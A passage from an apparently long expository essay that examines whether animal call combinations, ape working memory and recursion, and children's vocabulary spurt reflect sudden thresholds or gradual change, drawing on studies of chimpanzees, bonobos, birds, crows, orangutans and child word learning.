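- **New use.** Chimpanzees give a "hoo" mostly while feeding, travelling or resting, and a "pant" mostly during friendly contact and play. They gave hoo + pant almost only when making nests for the night, and its distance from every single call was more than 0.5.
- **Narrower use.** A "panted hoo" occurs in many situations. With a scream after it, it occurred mostly during travel and when groups met up.
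- **Combined use.** Hoo + grunt occurred mostly during feeding, when chimpanzees use both calls, and to a lesser extent during rest, when they use hoos.
- **Effect of order.** Chimpanzees gave grunt + hoo more often than hoo + grunt while travelling and less often while resting. Two of the four pairs that occurred in both orders showed a clear difference of this kind.

Two of the 16 pairs did not differ much in use from one of their component calls.

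### Are the combinations syntax?

Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, argues that neither study has demonstrated a rule. A person who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" immediately understands "bad mopper" without having heard it before, which is good evidence of a rule because they can't have memorised the phrase. An animal might instead learn or inherit a pair of calls as a single unit, as English speakers learn "go ape". The pair's meaning could still resemble the meanings of its parts if the pair had developed from those calls.

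Klinedinst finds no general rule across the four bonobo pairs, and counts only one chimpanzee pair that clearly fits each of the two compositional patterns, narrower use and combined use. Two separate utterances would also produce the combined-use pattern. A chimpanzee resting beside food has reason to make both a resting call and a feeding call, without joining them into a message. Crockford and colleagues cite a finding that chimpanzees were about twice as likely to produce sequences when two or more events happened at once, but this is equally consistent with combined messages and separate utterances.

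Girard-Buttoz and colleagues reply that if the calls were separate, their order wouldn't matter. This rules out calls that come together at random, but not calls that follow events as they happen, since an animal that rests and then feeds may call in a different order from one that feeds and then rests. The new uses, such as hoo + pant at nesting time, are harder to explain as separate utterances. But a pair whose meaning is unrelated to those of its parts is an idiom, and animals would have to learn or inherit each idiom separately. A system of idioms needs fewer sounds, which helps with the error limit, but it doesn't reduce the amount of learning, the source of syntax's advantage in the model of Nowak and colleagues.

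Researchers can test what listeners understand by playing recorded calls. Chimpanzees that heard a pair of calls associated with snakes looked towards the loudspeaker for almost a minute, compared with a few seconds for either call alone, and some leapt into a tree. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* points out that in a bird called the southern pied babbler, the response to an alert call followed by a recruitment call is more than the sum of the responses to each. These results suggest that the animals treat the pair as a unit, but don't show whether they work out its meaning from the parts.

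The closest thing to a "bad mopper" test comes from Japanese tits, which mob a predator when they hear an alert call followed by a recruitment call. When researchers replaced the recruitment call with a willow tit's, the birds still responded much as they do to their own mobbing call. Klinedinst isn't convinced, because some tits recognise the mobbing calls of species they have never met. If Japanese tits can do this too, the artificial call may not have been entirely new to them. Testing Japanese tits that have never lived near willow tits would help settle this.

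Apes may also be less unusual than the 2025 studies suggest. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning*, which covers 1,751 utterances, reports that female sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey, give "grunt + twitter" mainly while feeding and "twitter + grunt" mainly in friendly contact with infants. Researchers find more combinations as they study more whole repertoires, so uneven sampling could explain part of the apparent gap between species.

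### Combinations also make searching harder

The same multiplication that creates messages makes it hard to find the useful ones. Someone who has b options at each step and wants to plan d steps ahead has b^d sequences to consider. With ten options, a million evaluations cover six steps, and covering nine takes a billion. In general, N evaluations reach a depth of

d = log N / log b.

Doubling N therefore adds log 2 / log b steps, whatever the starting point. That is one step with two options, 0.30 with ten and 0.15 with a hundred. More options make more plans possible, but reduce how far ahead someone can look with the same effort.

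Search can still produce an apparent threshold. Suppose exactly one of the million six-step sequences works, and someone tries sequences in random order without repeating any. The chance of success is 0.1% after 1,000 tries, 1% after 10,000, 10% after 100,000 and 100% after a million. This chance rises in proportion to the number of tries, but on a graph with a logarithmic scale for tries, it stays near zero across most of the graph and then rises steeply.

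If the searcher can tell that the first three steps are right before trying the rest, each half takes at most 1,000 tries, for a total of 2,000 instead of a million. Syntax similarly lets a listener who knows the rule look up a noun and a verb instead of searching through 2,500 memorised sentences. Longer sentences bring back some of the difficulty, because the same words can be grouped in different ways. If neighbouring words or groups are joined two at a time, three words can be grouped in 2 ways, five in 14 and ten in 4,862. Toya and Hashimoto (2018), in *Recursive Combination Has Adaptability in Diversifiability of Production and Material Culture*, note that this ambiguity can cause misunderstandings, which makes the evolution of complex grammar harder to explain by communication alone.

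In one simulation, agents made products by joining parts, either one at a time or by building a component, setting it aside and adding it later. Setting components aside helped when the environment rewarded varied products, and when having several ways to make the same product protected against failure. The ability evolved more readily when agents had more time and handling parts took less effort. For it to evolve, agents needed a reason to make different products, not just a large number of possible ones, and each step could not take too much effort.

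### From possible messages to a new ability

Chimpanzees provide a test of whether having many possible messages leads to a new ability. Their 12 call types allow 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples of different calls. An earlier study of the Ivory Coast population, *Chimpanzees produce diverse vocal sequences with ordered and recombinatorial properties*, found that most calls combine with most others. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues report that 46 of the 58 pairs in that study also occurred within triples. They also cite 131 situations in which chimpanzees call, far more than the 12 call types, and argue that chimpanzees therefore meet the conditions in Nowak and colleagues' model.

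The count of 131 situations doesn't establish whether syntax would benefit chimpanzees. In the model, that depends on how many relevant events each word would appear in, which depends on how the situations break down into reusable parts. If the 131 situations are combinations of 20 objects and 20 actions, each word would appear in about 6.6 of them, and syntax would be advantageous. With 60 objects and 60 actions, each word would appear in about 2.2, and it wouldn't be. The threshold is about 44 of each. Nobody knows which number is right for chimpanzees, or how many of the situations are worth communicating about.

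The mechanism may not apply to chimpanzees. In the model, whole-event signals fail because people don't have enough occasions to learn them all. But chimpanzees seem to inherit most of their single calls, which are very similar across populations, so having too few chances to learn wouldn't limit how many they have. The error limit is a better candidate explanation because it also applies to inherited signals.

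Producing many sequences isn't enough for syntax. Birds and some primates sing long and varied songs, yet Crockford and colleagues report no conclusive case of an animal conveying three or more meanings in one utterance. They suggest that a lack of voluntary control over calls, a shortage of things to say or an inability to organise signals hierarchically could hold a species back. *Systems Underlying Human and Old World Monkey Communication* proposes that monkey calls fit a frame with two slots. With 12 calls, two slots allow at most 144 messages, and doubling the number of calls raises this only to 576. A language with no fixed limit on sentence length can exceed any such number without adding words. On this view, human language differs from monkey calls in its ability to keep extending a combination, and gradually adding calls would never produce that ability.

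Crockford and colleagues describe how young chimpanzees start with mostly single calls and gradually expand their vocal repertoire about threefold over their first ten years. Infant mangabeys, by contrast, already produce sequences as long and varied as those of adults. Researchers could play new pairs of familiar calls to young chimpanzees of different ages to test whether their understanding improves along with their repertoire, and whether it does so gradually or suddenly.

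## Working memory and recursion in apes, monkeys and humans

Recursion lets a speaker keep extending a combination by applying an operation to its own output, as when one clause goes inside another. This takes memory because the speaker has to return to the outer clause after finishing the inner one. Several researchers have proposed that apes lack recursion because their working memory, the amount of information they can hold and use at one moment, is slightly too small. On this view, human working memory grew gradually, and a new kind of thought appeared once it was large enough.

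### Why each level of nesting needs another slot

*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) gives the example "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed." The sentence is grammatical, but people struggle to understand it. It means the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. Linguists call this structure centre-embedding because one clause sits in the middle of another.

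In "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", the listener hears three nouns before the first verb. "Saw" belongs to the mouse, "attacked" to the chef and "laughed" to the senator, so the listener has to hold all three nouns and then use them in reverse order. "The senator the chef attacked laughed" requires holding two nouns, and "The senator laughed" requires one. Each further level of embedding adds another. The order of the words causes the difficulty, not the number of events. "The mouse saw the chef who attacked the senator who laughed" describes the same three events, but each verb comes soon after its noun, so the listener never has to hold more than one noun at a time.

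Suppose memory consists of a fixed number of slots, each holding one noun. Someone with one slot cannot nest clauses, and someone with two can nest them once. Ten nouns and ten verbs make 100 simple sentences, 10,000 sentences with one nested clause, and a million with two. Each extra slot therefore adds a class of sentences 100 times as large as the one before.

The change looks different if people forget items at random. Suppose a listener has a fixed chance of forgetting a noun at each noun or verb that comes between it and its own verb. With one nested clause, the listener has to remember "senator" through two words. With two, the listener has to remember "senator" through four words and "chef" through two, which makes six chances to forget. With three, there are twelve. The table gives the chance that the listener still remembers every noun when its verb arrives.

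| Chance of surviving each word | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nested clause | 49% | 64% | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| Two nested clauses | 12% | 26% | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| Three nested clauses | 1% | 7% | 28% | 54% | 89% |

Here, deeper nesting requires a more reliable memory, but no level of nesting has a threshold. If a researcher tested only two species, with memory reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.95, and used only sentences with two nested clauses, the species would score 12% and 74%, and the researcher might well report a new ability.

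### Read's estimate of chimpanzee memory

The anthropologist Dwight Read developed the slot version of the argument for apes. In *Working Memory* (2008), he proposes that chimpanzees can hold two, or at most three, concepts in mind, and that recursion needs more.

The main evidence comes from nut-cracking at Bossou in Guinea, where chimpanzees put a nut on a loose stone and hit it with another stone. At about a year and a half, infants can perform each action separately. At two and a half they combine two, such as putting a nut on the anvil and hitting it with their knuckles. They manage the whole sequence at about three and a half. Over 16 years of observation, none of the 22 chimpanzees under three cracked nuts, and 22 of the 29 older ones did. The other seven did not, although they had watched it done many times. One of them, a seven-year-old female, still put the nut on the anvil and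 hit it with her hand or foot, as infants do.

Read argues that these chimpanzees can hold only two of the three objects in mind. At Taï in Ivory Coast, all the chimpanzees crack nuts, using roots and rock outcrops as anvils. Because these anvils are fixed, the chimpanzees only have to keep the nut and the hammer in mind. This comparison is the best part of the evidence, because the memory load differs while the task stays much the same. It would be stronger if the same animals had tried both kinds of anvil.

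Read also considers other explanations for why some chimpanzees never learn to crack nuts. Two of the females who never cracked nuts had offspring who learned, so a chimpanzee can learn without a nut-cracking mother. Scrounging doesn't seem to explain the failures either, since no chimpanzee that had learned to crack nuts is known to have stopped. In three studies of captive or released chimpanzees, 18 of 24 learned, almost the same proportion as at Bossou.

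The number of slots is much less certain. Other researchers count nut-cracking as two steps with two objects each, first nut and anvil, then hammer and nut. On their count, it needs three slots only when a chimpanzee also wedges a stone under the anvil to steady it, which observers have seen in just a few animals, and otherwise needs two. Read replies that a loose anvil can tilt, so the chimpanzee has to attend to all three objects at once. Both counts infer memory capacity from nut-cracking, the behaviour that capacity is supposed to explain. An independent measure would be better, and one exists for Ai, a captive chimpanzee who had learned to recall five numerals in order. She later became the only one of three chimpanzees in one of these studies who failed to learn nut-cracking, and a shortage of slots is unlikely to explain why.

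Development provides a second line of evidence. Chimpanzees first use a single tool at about 40 months, coordinate two objects at 60 and coordinate three or more at 114. Human children reach the same stages at about half those ages (20, 30 and 50 months). Coordinating three or more objects seems to be close to the limit of what chimpanzees can do.

Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put chimpanzee working memory at 2 ± 1 items, against the classic human figure of 7 ± 2, and compare adult chimpanzees to children of four or five. They also conclude that children's capacity grows in a straight line until about puberty. If it reaches seven items at age 12, the line passes two items just before age four and three items at about five and a half. A threshold explanation depends on a steady rise like this. But Read had rescaled each of the 12 studies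 behind the line so that the study's average fell on the line. The fit therefore supports steady growth but doesn't show how many items a child can hold at a given age. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that adults can hold only about four items without memory tricks such as grouping. If capacity reaches four items at age 12, the same line passes two items after age six.

### The numeral test

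The best-known evidence that chimpanzees have good memories comes from Ayumu, Ai's son. In his task, numerals appear briefly on a touchscreen, blank squares cover them, and the chimpanzee has to touch the squares in numerical order. Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that when five numerals were shown for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%.

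The students had had little practice. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that the chimpanzees had practised for a year, with four 50-trial sessions a week, or roughly 10,000 trials in total. In 2009, Silberberg and Kearns found that people could match Ayumu's accuracy with practice. On tests with six numerals, chimpanzees were right 65% of the time and humans 80%.

This removes the evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, but 65% accuracy is still hard to reconcile with a memory of two or three items. A chimpanzee that remembered the first three of six numerals and guessed the order of the rest would be right 17% of the time. If it remembered only two, it would be right 4% of the time. Read and colleagues nevertheless count the numeral results as evidence for 2 ± 1. Practised chimpanzees may remember the display as a single pattern instead of six separate items, which would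 reconcile the figures. If so, the number of slots depends on what counts as an item, and we can learn little about how far apart the species are by comparing two tools with seven digits.

### When human memory might have grown

Coolidge and Wynn (2005), in *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*, propose a late and fairly sudden change. They suggest that a mutation between about 60,000 and 130,000 years ago affected networks in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. The mutation may have increased working memory in general, including the ability to plan and control attention, or it may have enlarged the phonological loop, the part of working memory that stores speech sounds and keeps them active by silent repetition. A larger loop would let a listener keep the start of a long sentence in mind until its end. Psychologists have disputed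 whether the loop limits how people produce and understand speech.

The loop has a plausible anatomical basis. *From imitation to meaning* (García, Zamorano and Aboitiz, 2014) describes a pathway between the brain's hearing areas and Broca's area, a frontal region involved in speech. Researchers associate this pathway with memory for speech sounds. Macaques have a similar but apparently much weaker connection. This looks like a difference of degree, although comparing living species cannot show when the human connection became stronger or whether it did so gradually.

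Stone tools might show when this threshold was crossed, if archaeologists agreed on what counts as nested planning and which tools require it. Asano (2021), in *The evolution of hierarchical structure building capacity for language and music*, argues that the earliest toolmakers only had to strike off one flake after another. Makers of Acheulean tools, such as hand axes, prepared the stone before striking, so one action served another. These tools first appear more than 1.5 million years ago, long before the mutation Coolidge and Wynn propose, and later versions involve more levels of preparation, which suggests that the ability grew gradually. But some archaeologists see nested planning in the earliest tools, while others see it only in much later ones that combine a shaft, a stone point and binding.

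### How a difference of degree could become one of kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans differ from other primates in general information capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that the brain can store and pass between its systems. They attribute this difference to genetic changes that produced more neurons in the cortex, and their explanation doesn't rely on a particular mutation or kind of memory. Language, mathematics, complex tools and reasoning about other minds all depend on combining several pieces of information, so an increase in general capacity would improve all of them. A separate adaptation for grammar would not explain the differences in abilities other than language.

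They derive three predictions from this. Other species should have some success at supposedly human abilities, they should do worse than humans even on simple tests of learning and memory, and small increases in capacity should sometimes produce new abilities. The evidence for the second prediction is extensive:

| Task | Humans | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to learn to pick the odd object out of three with 90% accuracy | 203 at ages 3–5, 96 at age 6 | 2,208 for chimpanzees, 3,508 for monkeys |
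| Trials needed to tell sequences apart with 90% accuracy | 30 | 400 for macaques |
| Longest sequence of positions remembered above chance | 6 | 3 or 4 for baboons |
| Cards tracked in a game of matching pairs | 12 | Fewer than 4 for chimpanzees and macaques |

For the third prediction, they argue that a learner who can hold fewer than four items in memory cannot detect many rules. For example, a repeating pair is apparent in ABAB but not in AB or ABA. Similarly, a learner who sees only AB cannot tell whether the rule is to repeat the pair (ABAB) or to nest one pair inside another (AABB).

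They tested this with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that generates a sequence. The program for "abbabbabb", for example, joins b to b, puts a in front and repeats the result three times. If no program is shorter than the sequence, the model can only memorise it and learns nothing about what comes next. The model started to find useful rules only when it could hold more than about four or five items in memory.

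The exact number depends on which operations the model starts with. Suppose each letter adds one unit to a program's length. If the instruction to repeat also adds one unit, the program for ABAB is three units long, which is already shorter than the sequence. If the instruction adds three units, the program is five units long and becomes shorter than the sequence only at ABABAB. An animal that notices repetition easily could therefore discover the rule with less memory than one that doesn't. Each rule requires a minimum amount of memory, but a learner that reaches it doesn't improve suddenly, because the benefit starts small. With the three-unit instruction, the program is one unit shorter than the sequence at six letters, three at eight and five at ten.

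Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers whose memory depends on the length n of the input. If the memory grows more slowly than log(log n), the computer can recognise only "regular" patterns, which a device with a fixed number of internal states can check. Unlimited nesting is not one of these patterns. This is a real discontinuity, but any fixed number of slots falls below it, whether two or a thousand, because the memory doesn't grow with the sentence. The theorem therefore doesn't show that going from three slots to four changes anything fundamental.

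Studies of individual learners fit the general argument better. In one project, a child and a bonobo, both two years old, had been learning to use a keyboard of symbols and understand speech since they were three months old. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could use word order to tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but struggled with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which names two things to give. This is consistent with a memory limit, though two learners are too few to establish a difference between species.

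The evidence from child development is harder to fit to a threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children become able to combine four items between the ages of three and five. They also cite a scheme in which children handle rules with one relation at age one, two at age two, three at age five and four at age eleven. An ability that appears at age four in one test and age eleven in another either develops gradually or depends heavily on the test.

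The most serious difficulty is that language increases the capacity that is supposed to explain it. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves point out that a word such as "aunt" packs several relations into one item. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" are better at comparing relations than those that haven't. Most of the human scores come from people who already have language, so language may account for part of the gap. Human schooling and culture may widen it further.

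### Recursion as present or absent

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed in 2002 that recursion may be the only part of the language faculty that is unique to humans. In later versions of the theory, the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky reduce it to a single operation called Merge, which takes two items and makes a set of them:

Merge(α, β) → {α, β}.

Fujita and Fujita (2021), in *Human language evolution*, use the phrase "green tea cup" to explain Merge, an operation that joins two items. If Merge joins "tea" and "cup" first and then adds "green", the result is {green, {tea, cup}}, a tea cup that is green. If it joins "green" and "tea" first, the result is {{green, tea}, cup}, a cup for green tea. Merge can build a structure of any size as long as it accepts its own output as input. An operation either accepts its own output or doesn't, so Berwick and Chomsky think Merge could not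 have existed in partial form, and they suggest that a simple mutation produced it by rewiring the brain. That would not be a threshold effect in the usual sense, because nothing increased gradually beforehand.

Supporters of this view don't accept memory limits as a counterargument. In *On recursion* (2014), Watumull, Hauser and colleagues define recursion as a property of the procedure that produces sentences, not of the sentences themselves. They compare this procedure to a machine that calculates the digits of π. Even if the machine has room to write only two digits, its rules determine the third. In the same way, a person's grammar determines the meaning of a sentence with ten nested clauses, although nobody can follow the sentence by ear.

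The distinction is sound, but it makes the theory difficult to test on animals. An ape that had Merge but could hold only two items would behave the same as an ape that could only make pairs. One way to tell them apart is to give the ape an external memory aid. Someone who gets lost in the sentence about the senator can work it out with pencil and paper without learning any new grammar. If apes could build nested structures as soon as they had a way to keep the parts in view, that would suggest that memory had been limiting them. The work with chimpanzees that had tokens for "same" and "different" comes close to this test, but learning the tokens may also have taught them the relations.

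Fujita and Fujita accept Merge but reject the idea that it appeared suddenly. They propose that it developed from the planning of actions, in three steps that match how children combine nesting cups. The first is to put one cup into another. The second is to keep adding cups to the same one, which corresponds to {green, {tea, cup}}. The third is to put a small cup into a medium one and then move both together into a large one, as in {{green, tea}, cup}. Animal calls would be at the first step and human language at the third, which requires attention to two targets at once. They suggest that better working memory helped our ancestors reach the third step. A few captive chimpanzees have managed the third strategy with cups after intensive training, so it isn't completely beyond apes.

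Berwick and Chomsky could reply that the second step already applies an operation to its own output, and is therefore Merge. The steps would then describe how well a creature uses recursion, but recursion itself would still have been gained in a single change. Both sides can accept that the use of nesting grew gradually, but they disagree about whether the first application of the operation to its own output needed a special cause.

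### Nested sequences in monkeys, children and crows

Experiments have tested whether animals can learn nesting. In an early study, cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, learned sequences in which two kinds of syllable alternated, but not sequences in which a run of one kind had to be followed by an equally long run of the other. Such results are hard to interpret even when animals succeed, because an animal can also match the runs by counting.

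Ferrigno and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by asking subjects to produce sequences. They tested three macaques, American children, American adults and adults from an indigenous group in the Bolivian Amazon. Subjects learned to touch symbols such as brackets in nested orders, for example { ( ) } and { [ ] }, and then received a new combination, such as ( ) and [ ], to put in any order. A subject who had learned nesting would produce ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. But a subject could also pass the training by learning only which symbols come early and which come late.

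Two of the 24 possible orders of four brackets are nested, so random touching would produce nesting 8% of the time. The more important alternative is that subjects touch the opening brackets first and the closing brackets last. This rule allows four orders, two nested and two crossed, such as ( [ ) ]. A subject following it would therefore nest half of the time without matching any pairs. Evidence of matching would be that nested orders are more common than crossed ones.

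Cantlon and Piantadosi, who co-authored the study, write that all the human groups tended to generalise by nesting, while the macaques did so only after additional training. The children nested in about 40% of trials. After the extra training, two of the three monkeys produced nested orders more often than other kinds. The children's working memory predicted how much they nested.

Liao and colleagues (2022) gave a similar task to two crows, which also nested in about 40% of trials and didn't need the monkeys' extra training. With three pairs of brackets, choosing the opening brackets first would produce a nested order only one time in six, but the crows still favoured nesting. Crows and humans have no recent common ancestor that could plausibly have passed on the ability, and crows' brains are much smaller, though densely packed with neurons. If these crows were nesting, the ability doesn't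 require a mutation unique to humans. But they may not have been following a general rule. An animal may find it easiest to choose the partner of the bracket it touched last, because that bracket is freshest in its memory, and repeating this produces nesting. Watumull and colleagues deny that success with embedded sequences is evidence of recursion in their sense.

The experiments are also weaker evidence for the memory hypothesis than they seem. Nested and crossed orders of two pairs both require the animal to hold two unmatched brackets. Under the random forgetting described earlier, they are also equally likely to fail, because in each order the animal has to remember the opening brackets across a total of two intervening items. A lack of slots therefore cannot explain why a monkey prefers one order to the other. The correlation in children is suggestive, but memory, attention and experience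 with brackets and games all increase with age.

Interfering with memory directly would be a better test. In one experiment, researchers cooled part of the prefrontal cortex in rhesus monkeys while the animals had to remember something for 12 seconds. According to Read and colleagues, cooling made no difference at 9 to 16 months of age, but reduced performance by 7–8% at 19 to 31 months and by 21–25% at 36 months. Researchers could use the same method on monkeys that have learned both nested and unnested sequences of equal length. If nesting depends especially on working memory, cooling should disrupt the nested sequences more, and the disruption should increase with the depth of nesting.

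### Nested rhythms in orangutan calls

All of these animals learned artificial symbols from humans. In *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, De Gregorio, Gamba and Lameira (2025) looked for nesting in natural calls. An experimenter crawled along the forest floor in Sumatra under a sheet with a tiger pattern or one of three other designs, and the researchers recorded the alarm calls of seven wild adult females. They grouped the calls in 14 recordings by the length of the pauses between them. Calls no more than 0.2 seconds apart formed a combination, combinations up to 2 seconds apart formed a bout, and bouts up to 20 seconds apart formed a series.

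They then tested each level for a regular beat by dividing each interval by the sum of itself and the next, which gives 0.5 when the two intervals are equal. Values close to 0.5 were more common than values slightly further away at all three levels, where the average intervals were 0.26, 1.1 and 8.7 seconds. The researchers call this a regular rhythm inside a regular rhythm inside a regular rhythm. Earlier work had found two such levels in the long calls of male orangutans in Borneo. In this study, the females' individual calls were significantly regular only in response to the tiger pattern, and their bouts were slower in response to the other patterns.

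Sorting pauses by length groups similar intervals together, so even random calling would produce a small excess of values around 0.5. If the intervals varied independently and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the reported averages and spreads, values near 0.5 would be about 5–10% more common than those on either side. The reported excess is roughly 40–125%, so the regularity is probably real.

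This pattern may not be recursion. A clock that ticks every second and chimes every quarter of an hour also has one regular rhythm inside another, but no tick has to be held in memory until a later one completes it. Nothing in the orangutans' calls has to be matched with something earlier, in the way that "laughed" has to be matched with "the senator". De Gregorio and colleagues themselves suggest that the longest intervals may be a by-product of resting between series or of pausing to watch the predator.

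They interpret the step from two levels to three as support for gradual evolution, and suspect that longer calls might contain a fourth level. They also suggest that nested calls may appear once a brain's networks pass some threshold of complexity. They didn't measure the complexity of any brain, so this is speculation for now.

### Memory and language evolving together

If language makes a better memory useful, natural selection, rather than drift, could push a population's memory across a threshold. Gong and Shuai (2015) simulated this with ten artificial speakers in *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin*. Their simulation models long-term memory (the number of words and phrases a speaker can store), not working memory, and it doesn't include nested clauses.

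The speakers have 64 things to say, such as "the tiger runs" or "the tiger chases the fox". They begin with eight shared signals, each for a whole event. A listener remembers recent signals and their apparent meanings, compares them, and stores any recurring part as a word. For example, if two signals about running share a syllable, that syllable may come to mean "run". Speakers strengthen the rules that work and forget the others.

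Gong and Shuai first kept memory capacity fixed. With room for fewer than about 30 words or phrases, no widely understood language developed. Above 30, understanding rose with capacity, and above 45 it was consistently high. Because the rise is spread over a 50% increase in memory, it looks more like a gradual crossover than a jump. The threshold is surprisingly high, since 12 words are enough to express all 64 meanings. Speakers probably need the extra room for competing words and for signals that each describe a whole event while the shared vocabulary is still forming, though Gong and Shuai leave the question open.

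They then let children inherit their parents' memory capacity, with occasional small changes up or down. When the speakers who understood others best were more likely to have children, average capacity rose from 30 to about 38 over 2,000 generations, and the share of meanings that speakers understood rose from 12.5% to about 80%. Without this selection, neither changed much. Populations that started at 20, well below the threshold, also crossed it when given 5,000 generations. Those that started at 60 stayed there because they already had enough memory.

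The simulation shows that large memories don't have to come before language. A little language can favour slightly better memories, which then support more language. However, larger memories have no disadvantages in this model, whereas real brain tissue uses a great deal of energy. If the model included that energy use, a population far below the threshold might never evolve towards it, because a small increase in memory would improve understanding too little to make up for the extra energy.

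## The vocabulary spurt and the start of grammar in children

Children say their first words between about 8 and 14 months of age and add new ones slowly at first. On average they have about 300 words at 24 months and 60,000 at 18 years. Many psychologists have described a vocabulary spurt, in which word learning suddenly speeds up when a child can say about 50 words. According to one textbook, children learn one to three new words a month before the spurt, and many learn 10 to 20 a week after it.

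Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that would begin at about this point. The best known is the "naming insight", a child's realisation that things have names. Other psychologists linked the spurt to sorting objects into categories, picking out words in speech, or retrieving words from memory. Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, object that researchers had counted almost any increase in the rate of learning as a spurt. A child who learned a little faster every week, without any sudden change, would have met the usual criteria.

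### Acceleration without a change in the learner

Suppose a child hears each of ten words once a day. One word takes 10 days to learn, two take 20, three take 30 and four take 40. The child knows 1 word on day 10, 3 on day 20, 6 on day 30 and 10 on day 40. Vocabulary grows faster and faster, although the child makes the same progress on every word every day.

In *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, McMurray (2007) simulated a child learning 10,000 words. Every word gained one point at each time step, and the model learned a word when that word's points reached its threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 4,000 points. Few words had low thresholds, so vocabulary grew slowly at first, then faster as the model reached the large group of words with thresholds near the average. Growth slowed again when only a few words with very high thresholds remained.

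The table applies the same method to invented numbers, chosen to resemble a child's word learning. The child learns 2,000 words at an average age of 30 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months.

| Age in months | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words known | 3 | 12 | 46 | 134 | 317 | 617 | 1,000 |
| New words in the last three months | | 9 | 34 | 88 | 183 | 300 | 383 |

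In an influential 1990 study, Goldfield and Reznick counted 10 new words in two and a half weeks as a spurt. The child in the table reaches that rate at about 18 months, with roughly 45 words. This is almost exactly where textbooks place the spurt, even though nothing special happens to the child at that age.

The bell curve is a reasonable guess because a word's difficulty depends on many things, such as how often people say it, how it sounds and where children hear it, and sums of many independent factors tend to follow a bell curve. Vocabulary growth would also speed up in the model with other distributions, as long as there were more hard words than easy ones. If every level of difficulty had the same number of words, vocabulary would grow at a constant rate.

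McMurray also based the thresholds on how often the 2,000 most common English words occur, and learning again accelerated. It accelerated even when all words had the same threshold and only one word, drawn at random according to its frequency, gained a point at each step. Learning also accelerated in a version where each word the model learned made the remaining words harder, so acceleration is not evidence that early words help children learn later ones.

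Each word is a scoring step in the sense used earlier, as are some benchmarks, according to critics of reported jumps in language models. Adding up thousands of these steps gives an upward-bending curve. Adding up the points instead would give a straight line until the child finished learning the first words.

The model shows that the learner doesn't have to change, but real children do. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* reports that children's word recognition speed is related to their vocabulary growth. *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition* finds that a changing learning rate best fits the words children learn later. A gradual improvement in learning would make the curve steeper, but it wouldn't create a threshold at 50 words.

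### What individual growth curves show

Ganger and Brent defined a spurt as a transition from a slow stage of learning to a faster one that lasts. They plotted each child's rate of learning, in new words per day, against the number of words the child already knew. If a child had a spurt, the rate should start low, rise rapidly and then stay high, which makes an S-shaped (logistic) curve. If not, the rates should fit a quadratic curve, which can rise steadily or bend but has no such transition. They counted a spurt only if its midpoint fell between 20 and 90 words and the logistic curve made the data at least 100 times more probable than the quadratic did.

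The child in the table would fail this test because their rate of word learning rises steadily, with no step. The child learns about 9 words a month when they know 20, about 19 when they know 50 and about 32 when they know 90.

Ganger and Brent's own data came from daily diaries in which parents of twins recorded the words each twin used. Of 20 children, one from each pair, 4 had a spurt. Ganger and Brent then looked at nouns alone, since some psychologists think naming objects drives the spurt, and only 1 of 11 children had one. They also searched up to 150 words in case the spurt came late, and found one in 3 of 18 children, never after 91 words. Goldfield and Reznick's study had reported spurts in 13 of 18 children. When Ganger and Brent applied their test to 17 of those 18, they found one clear case. With one more child from an older diary study, the total was 5 of 38 children with a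 spurt, or 7 if borderline cases count.

Ganger and Brent's test can miss real spurts because it requires strong evidence from noisy records. In the reanalysis of Goldfield and Reznick's data, the logistic curve had its midpoint in the right range for 13 children, but for 10 of them, the shares of variation explained by the two curves were within two percentage points of each other. Measurements taken every two and a half weeks are often too sparse to distinguish the curves. The twins' daily diaries are more detailed, but parents may have confused which twin said what, and Ganger and Brent averaged the learning rate over nine words at a time, which would blur a very brief transition. They established only that most children show no clear evidence of a spurt.

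*Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants* (2024) seems to contradict the earlier studies, reporting a spurt in 76% of 45 infants in at least one measure of their vocabulary. But it used a different definition and fitted logistic curves to vocabulary size over time instead of to the rate of learning. The vocabulary of the child in the table also follows an S-shaped curve over time, so a spurt in this sense doesn't require a new mechanism.

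The same study is a better test of the mechanisms, because its infants were learning English, French or both. Infants who heard more of a language had an earlier spurt in it, and bilingual infants were less likely to have one in their weaker language. If the spurt came from realising that things have names, bilingual infants should benefit in both languages. The study concludes that the results favour a gradual build-up of experience over a cognitive change.

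*Sociodemographic and Pre-Linguistic Factors in Early Vocabulary Acquisition* still gives the older interpretation, which attributes faster learning to a new learning procedure that children acquire after about 50 words. But an exponential curve fits its data best. Such a curve grows by the same percentage every month, so it has no special point at 50 words or anywhere else.

### Does grammar need a critical mass of words?

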